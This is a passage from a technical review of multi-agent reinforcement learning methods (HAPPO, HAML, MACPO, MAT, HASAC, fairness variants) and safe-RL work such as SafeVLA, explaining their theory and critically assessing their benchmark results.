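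The group ran both algorithms with five random seeds against IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO. Both started unsafe but quickly reduced their costs to zero or nearly zero, while the three older methods largely violated the limits. MACPO's costs fell more steadily. MAPPO-Lagrangian was less exact early in training, which the group attributed to its taking only five gradient steps per update, but it generally earned more reward. It outperformed MAPPO, which had no constraints, on the ant tasks. Neither method earned more reward than unconstrained HAPPO on any task.

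These results are good evidence that the algorithms can learn to avoid simulated hazards, and that doing so reduces reward somewhat. They are weaker evidence that the algorithms' constraint methods are necessary, because none of the older methods received cost information. A version of HAPPO with a fixed penalty would have been a more informative comparison. The ant and half-cheetah tasks also don't test conflicts between agents' limits, since the agents are parts of one body and the cost depends on the position of its torso.

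In the 2023 article in *Artificial Intelligence*, Gu and colleagues presented the work as a method for controlling several robots. They added a third simulated benchmark, Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, and reported state-of-the-art results in balancing reward and safety across all three. The abstract describes MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian more carefully, as "approximations to the theoretical solution", although the article's highlights still list both guarantees for MACPO. In *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented another safe multi-agent method, MAFOCOPS, designed to perform well while avoiding unsafe actions.

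### When no violation is acceptable

For many robots, the appropriate limit on collisions is zero. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at MIT, explain why a Lagrangian multiplier works badly in this case. The multiplier falls only when the number of violations is below the limit. That number can't be below zero, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. As it grows, the updates that push the policy away from danger grow too, and training becomes unstable.

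Zhang's group tested MAPPO-Lagrangian on six tasks with simple simulated vehicles and two from Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, using three seeds. With the official learning rate and an initial Lagrange multiplier of 1, the agents generally performed their tasks well but often violated the safety constraint. With an initial multiplier of 5, they were safer but performed much worse, and in one corridor task they ignored their goals entirely. Raising the learning rate to 0.003 made training less smooth. The group left out MACPO because earlier results had shown that it performed similarly but took much longer to train.

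Their own algorithm, Def-MARL, doesn't use a Lagrange multiplier. It trains each policy to work with many different targets for task performance, and at run time each agent picks the most ambitious target it predicts is safe. Def-MARL kept nearly 100% of agents safe and performed about as well as the unsafe methods, with the same settings on every task. The comparison somewhat disadvantages MAPPO-Lagrangian, because that algorithm aims to limit an average and Zhang's group used their own implementation of it. But its sensitivity to the multiplier's starting value is a practical problem for anyone who wants to use it on a robot.

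Def-MARL also worked on real drones. In one test, three small quadcopters had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover a set of goals. With Def-MARL, they succeeded from all 16 starting positions. A conventional controller that plans separately for each drone succeeded from 62.5% of them, and one that plans centrally succeeded from none. The drone tests didn't compare Def-MARL with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian or any other reinforcement-learning method.

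### From simulation to robots

The 2021 paper ended with a plan to try the algorithms on physical robots. Its first author, Gu, did so without Yang in *Safe Multiagent Learning With Soft Constrained Policy Optimization in Real Robot Control* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2024). They developed a framework with soft constraints that works with existing multi-agent algorithms and doesn't require engineers to tune the safety limits by hand. They tested it in simulation and on real robots, and report a better balance of reward and safety than several strong baselines.

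Researchers still use the 2021 algorithms as reference points, as in *SafeDiSTL*. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also from October 2026, includes MACPO in its study of weaknesses in safe multi-agent methods. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues consider the guarantees too soft for strict safety, whether they come from constrained optimisation, penalties or filters that block unsafe actions.

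Yang's group has since applied constraints to single robots that follow written instructions. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and trained it further with a Lagrange multiplier for safety. SafeVLA keeps the idea of weighting a constraint with a multiplier, but it has only one agent and so doesn't use the agent-by-agent updates.

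Training took place in simulated homes drawn from 150,000 scenes and 800,000 objects. The group made sure the homes contained hazards such as tight corners, fragile items placed close together, and knives balanced on table edges. Each safety violation had a cost of 1, and the cost limit was 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, an existing method that trains only for task success. The table gives the success rate and average total cost per attempt for SafeVLA, FLaRe, and a version of FLaRe that subtracts costs from the reward.

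| Task | SafeVLA | FLaRe | FLaRe with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 |
| Pick up an object | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 |
| Find it and pick it up | 63.7%, cost 8.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA's safety cost was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate was 3.85% higher, or about three percentage points. It also succeeded more often than any fixed-penalty version that met the same cost limit. That comparison, which the 2021 tests lacked, supports adjusting the penalty during training. Training on simple one-room scenes without the hazards raised the safety cost of finding an object from 1.9 to 5.0. But even the full version averaged about eight violations per attempt on the hardest task.

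The evidence from physical robots is much more limited. Zhang and colleagues ran the trained policy on a two-armed robot for a pick-up task and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no success rate or number of trials. The group's Safe RLHF uses a Lagrangian multiplier to balance helpfulness against harmlessness in language models. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that also handle images.

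SafeVLA has drawn much the same criticism as the multi-agent algorithms. *VLSA* (2025) points out that this kind of training makes unsafe actions less likely but nothing enforces a boundary while the robot is running, and it proposes adding a separate safety layer at that stage. *ShieldVLA* (2026) changes the training instead. Its method estimates from camera images whether the robot can still stay safe, pursues reward only where safety is still possible, and switches to recovery near danger. Across five benchmarks, its safety cost was 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

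## The general framework and its wider tests, 2022 to 2024

The 2021 proof does not cover HATRPO's KL limit or HAPPO's clipping. In August 2022, Kuba, Yang and four co-authors posted a framework that covers both. They named it heterogeneous-agent mirror learning (HAML), after a theory that Kuba and others had developed to explain why TRPO and PPO work for a single agent. HAML is central to the journal paper by Zhong and colleagues.

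### A template for algorithms

An HAML algorithm has three parts that its designer can choose:

- A drift D_m, which penalises agent m for changing its policy. It is zero at the old policy and never negative. Its slope at the old policy is also zero, so very small changes cost almost nothing.
- A neighbourhood, which is the set of policies the agent may pick from. It has to include every policy close enough to the old one.
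- A sampling distribution, which sets how much each state counts. Every state needs some weight, and the weights have to vary continuously with the joint policy.

The agents update in a random order, as in HATRPO. Agent m picks the policy in its neighbourhood that maximises the average, over states drawn from the sampling distribution, of

L_m(s) − D_m(s)

Here L_m(s) is the average of A_m in state s when the agents before m follow their new policies and agent m follows its candidate policy. The theorem is that the return never falls and converges to that of a Nash equilibrium, and that every joint policy the team can settle on is a Nash equilibrium.

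HAML doesn't need the constant C, which TRPO includes because a new policy may visit states where it does badly. An exact HAML update doesn't do badly in any state. An agent that keeps its old policy in a state scores zero there. If its best candidate scored below zero in some state, the agent could get a better average by going back to its old policy in that state alone, so the best candidate must score at least zero everywhere. Drifts are never negative, so by the decomposition lemma the new team's average joint advantage is at least zero in every state. The change in return is the discounted sum of these advantages over the states the new team visits, so it can't be negative.

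HATRPO fits the template with zero drift. Its neighbourhood is the set of policies within the average-KL limit δ, and its sampling distribution is how often the old team visited each state. HAPPO has no limit on the neighbourhood, and its clipping acts as a drift. For a probability ratio r and a weighted advantage A,

min( r·A, clip(r)·A ) = r·A − max( 0, (r − clip(r))·A )

The last term is the drift. Suppose A is 2 and the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2. At a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped score is 2.6 and the drift is 0.2, which leaves the clipped score of 2.4. The drift is zero at any ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, so its slope is also zero at the old policy, where the ratio is 1.

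This improves on the 2021 theorem because the guarantee now covers the objectives that HATRPO and HAPPO use. But it still assumes exact advantages, full observation and exact maximisation. The argument also requires that an agent can change its policy in one state without changing it in others. A neural network generally can't do this, because the same weights determine its behaviour in every state.

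The theorem also doesn't explain why cautious updates help. It also covers an algorithm with zero drift and no limit on the neighbourhood, where each agent jumps straight to the best action in every state, given what the earlier agents now do. This is how turn-taking reached the best result in the two-agent game. Large jumps are safe when the advantages are exact but dangerous when they are noisy estimates, and HAML doesn't account for estimation errors.

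Zhong's group used the template to derive three new algorithms, all with zero drift and no neighbourhood limit:

- HAA2C takes a few gradient steps on the weighted advantage, with no clipping or KL limit.
- HADDPG trains policies that always choose the same action in a given state. It learns from stored data, including data from much older policies, and each agent maximises the critic's estimate given the new actions of the agents before it.
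- HATD3 adds three stabilising techniques to HADDPG: a pair of critics to counter overestimation, smoothed target actions, and less frequent policy updates.

Their results support the point about caution. HAA2C was competitive on simple tasks with discrete actions but more erratic with continuous ones. The group attributed this to the lack of a constraint and to an update rule that can't be carried out exactly. HATD3 did better than HADDPG on every task, although the theorem gives both the same guarantee.

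### The six benchmarks

The journal paper tests the algorithms far more widely than the 2021 paper did. The table compares HAPPO with MAPPO, its closest rival.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Seeds | HAPPO against MAPPO | Did MAPPO share one network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Agent Particle Environment | 3, each with continuous and discrete actions | 3 | As good or better | Yes, except in one task |
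| Multi-Agent MuJoCo | 5, plus the 17-agent humanoid | At least 3 | Generally better | Yes |
| StarCraft (SMAC) | 10 maps | At least 3 | Mixed | Yes |
| SMACv2 | 5 maps | At least 3 | Mixed | Yes |
| Google Research Football | 5 | 6 | Better | Yes |
| Bi-DexterousHands | 3 | 3 | Better | No |

In football, HAPPO's lead over MAPPO was largest on the hard counterattack task, where HAPPO scored in 88.1% of attempts and MAPPO in 77.4%. MAPPO's results varied by about 11 points between seeds, so the size of this gap is uncertain. On another task, involving running, passing and shooting, the two were half a point apart. QMIX, which learns action values instead of training policies directly, stayed below 16% on all five tasks.

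On the original StarCraft maps, HAPPO or HATRPO came first or joint first on seven of the ten, often by small margins. They led on only one of the five SMACv2 maps, which have more randomness and more varied units. On one SMACv2 map, QMIX won 65.6% of its games and HAPPO 57.5%. On the map with ten units against eleven, MAPPO won 29.7%, HATRPO 19.3% and HAPPO 16.2%. These results fit poorly with the group's claim that its methods gain more as agents become more different. This may be because separate networks help most when each agent has a fixed role, such as moving a knee or an ankle.

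On the 17-agent humanoid task, MAPPO failed to learn, while HAPPO and HATD3 learned to walk. MAPPO used one network for all 17 joints and updated every agent at once. HAPPO did neither, so either difference could have caused the failure. On the five smaller MuJoCo tasks, MAPPO trailed by modest margins, and Zhong's group thought a single versatile network was enough there.

Two other comparisons better isolate the effect of the updates. HATD3 beat MATD3 on all five smaller MuJoCo tasks. MATD3 also gives each agent its own policy, but it updates each policy without accounting for the latest changes to the others. On Bi-DexterousHands, where MAPPO ran without a shared network, HAPPO beat it on all three tasks and its results varied less between seeds.

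Yang's group had built that benchmark. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator with two Shadow Hands, robotic hands with 24 degrees of freedom each. Researchers can treat joints, fingers or whole hands as agents, and these agents differ from one another far more than StarCraft soldiers do. The tasks follow the development of children's motor skills, from pushing a block (five to six months) to opening a door (13 months) and beyond. The simulator runs 2,048 copies at once on one graphics card and produces more than 30,000 frames a second, which suits methods like HAPPO that need fresh data for every round.

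Chen and colleagues found that PPO-type methods controlling simulated hands could master simple tasks up to the level of a four-year-old. Multi-agent methods helped further when the two hands had to cooperate closely, for example to lift a pot. In the journal paper's tests, also run in simulation, HAPPO did at least as well as a single PPO agent controlling everything, so dividing the hands among several agents didn't reduce performance.

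### Sharing, update order and running time

Zhong's group also altered HAPPO to use a shared network and tested it on a walking robot divided between two or six agents. It converged to worse policies than with separate networks, and the drop in performance was larger with six agents. This supports the view that sharing contributed to MAPPO's failure on the humanoid. A test of HAPPO with separate networks and simultaneous updates on that same humanoid is still missing.

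Fixing the update order hurt the two-agent team throughout training. The six-agent team learned faster at first with a fixed order but ended up performing worse. This test used HAPPO, so the 2021 test's use of HATRPO can't be the only reason for the conflict with Le and Ta's finding on update order.

Updating the agents in turn added little to the running time on these tasks. Over a million steps with a two-agent cheetah, updates took 8.6 seconds with HAPPO and 4.9 with MAPPO. The complete runs were close in length, at 203 and 198 seconds, because updates were only a small part of the work. On the humanoid, updates took 77 seconds with HAPPO and 71 with MAPPO, but HAPPO's complete run was shorter. In two longer runs of 10 million steps, HAPPO took 8% to 9% more time than MAPPO.

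These figures compare HAPPO with a MAPPO network that processes every agent's data. Agents with separate networks could update them in parallel on several processors, which would make HAPPO's sequential updates look slower by comparison. The overhead would also matter more with much larger networks, because updates would take up a larger share of the run.

### Letting agents see one another's actions

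Members of the group had already proposed a way to avoid waiting for each agent's update. Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, introduced the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), which uses the type of neural network behind language models. A language model produces a sentence one word at a time, and MAT produces a joint action one agent at a time:

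1. An encoder reads the observations of all the agents.
2. A decoder chooses the first agent's action.
3. It then chooses each later agent's action, with the earlier agents' actions as part of its input.

In the two-agent game, the second agent can see the first's action and choose the opposite, so the team always earns 2, even if the first agent chooses at random. HAPPO's agents choose independently, so they can earn 2 reliably only if each always takes the same action.

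During training, the program already has every agent's action stored, so it can compute all the agents' objectives at once, while a mask hides later agents' actions from earlier ones. The agents now take turns during execution rather than training, so execution is no longer decentralised: they need one another's observations and have to wait for one another's choices. When Wen and colleagues gave each agent a decentralised policy instead, the win rate fell by about 3 to 11 points on the four hardest StarCraft maps.

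Yang and his co-authors argue that MAT inherits HAPPO's monotonic improvement because each agent's objective takes the earlier agents' actions into account. This claim seems too strong, because the HAPPO proof is for agents with separate policies. MAT trains one network for all the agents, so an update for one agent can change how the others behave.

The experimental evidence for MAT is stronger. MAT beat MAPPO and HAPPO on almost all tasks, and it can handle teams of different sizes. After training on eight other StarCraft maps, it won 71% of games on a new 27-agent map with a tenth of the usual data. MAPPO won 27% under the same conditions, and MAT without the earlier training won almost none.

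Wen's tests probably exaggerate MAT's lead over HAPPO in StarCraft. HAPPO won less than 1% of games on four maps in those tests, but between 76% and 95% on the same maps in the journal paper, which used newer code and trained for two to five times as many steps.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games*, trained a second policy to choose the order in which agents act, based on the robot's current state. Their method, HPA, trains the agents with HAPPO and adds the earlier agents' actions to each agent's input. The order in which agents act is separate from the order in which HAPPO updates them.

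HPA averaged more reward than HAPPO on all four MuJoCo tasks in the study, from 5% more on a three-agent cheetah to 31% more on a two-agent walker. Part of the gain may come from the extra information about teammates' actions. But on the two-agent cheetah, HPA also clearly beat a version with the same information but a fixed order, so choosing the order helped there. HAPPO beat HATRPO on all four tasks, the reverse of the usual result in 2021, which suggests that their ranking depends heavily on settings.

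### Escaping poor equilibria

HAML guarantees a Nash equilibrium, but not a particular one. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. They earn 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B and 20 if both choose C, and all three outcomes are equilibria. When each agent starts with a 60% chance of choosing A and a 20% chance of choosing each alternative, exact calculations show that MAPPO and HAPPO both settle on A. Once the agents mostly choose A, an agent that tries C alone lowers the reward, so both stop trying it.

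Their algorithm, HASAC, pays agents to keep trying different actions. At each step it adds to the reward

τ × (sum of the agents' entropies)

The entropy of a policy measures how random it is, and the temperature τ sets how strongly that randomness is rewarded. An agent's best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's expected return, including later entropy bonuses, given how the agent's teammates behave. If an agent has two actions with Q values of 2 and 1, it picks the better one 73% of the time when τ = 1, almost always when τ = 0.1, and only 52% of the time when τ = 10.

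A joint policy in which every agent responds like this is a quantal response equilibrium. HASAC updates agents in turn, and the group proves that its exact version converges to such an equilibrium without the objective falling at any step. The group also extends HAML in the same way, with the original framework as the special case τ = 0. However, the objective now includes the entropy bonus, so the reward can fall even when the objective does not. The proof also does not guarantee convergence to the best equilibrium.

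In the three-action game, HASAC's results depended heavily on the temperature. At τ = 1, it got stuck on A, as HAPPO did. At τ = 5, both agents always chose C. At τ = 10 they both chose C 91% of the time, and at τ = 15 only 56%, because randomness had become worth more than some of the reward. In practice the program can tune the temperature automatically, but the theorem doesn't identify the right value.

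HASAC performed best on 31 of 35 tasks across six benchmarks. On one super-hard StarCraft map it won 95% of games, against 85% for MAPPO and 76% for HAPPO, though MAPPO beat it on the *corridor* map by 97.5% to 90%. On three difficult Bi-DexterousHands tasks, HASAC learned within 10 million steps, while every method that needs fresh data failed to. Some of its advantage comes from reusing old data, which HAPPO can't do. To test the role of randomness, Liu and Zhong's group compared HASAC with a version with deterministic policies and fixed exploration noise. On a MuJoCo ant, HASAC reached a higher reward and varied less between runs.

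### Agents with separate rewards

All of these methods assume that the agents want the same thing. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that each have their own reward. Adding the rewards together would let HATRPO run unchanged, but it could leave some agents with almost nothing. They replace the sum with one that gives more weight to agents who are doing badly. Agent j's advantage is divided by

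(ν + V_j)^α

where V_j is the agent's expected return, ν is a small positive constant, and α sets the strength of the preference for fairness. With α = 0 this is the ordinary sum. As α grows, the worst-off agent increasingly decides the outcome.

Suppose two agents have expected returns of 10 and 2, and a joint action would give the first 3 more and the second 1 less. The ordinary sum of their advantages is 2, so the team would learn to take the action. With α = 1, and ignoring ν, the total is 3/10 − 1/2 = −0.2, so the team learns to avoid it.

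The decomposition lemma still divides the weighted total among the agents, so the 2021 proof still works with a larger constant C. The team's fairness score never falls, and the exact procedure leads to Nash equilibria of that score. An agent might still raise its own reward at the others' expense, so the outcome may not be stable among selfish agents. The theory also requires rewards to be positive and bounded.

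Xu and colleagues tested fair versions of HATRPO and HAPPO on two simulated dilemmas. In one, agents pick apples that grow back only if enough are left. In the other, apples grow only if an agent spends time cleaning a river. Agents trained with the fair versions generally shared the apples more equally than those trained with the originals and collected slightly more of them, although the gain in the river task was minimal. Training became unstable when α was above 1 because the updates depended heavily on whichever agent was learning worst.

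Fair HATRPO and fair HAPPO compared less favourably with FMAPPO, an earlier fairness method based on PPO that has no guarantee. In the apple-picking task, FMAPPO matched fair HATRPO on harvest and equality. It collected more apples than fair HAPPO but shared them less equally. In the river task, FMAPPO seemed to do better than both.
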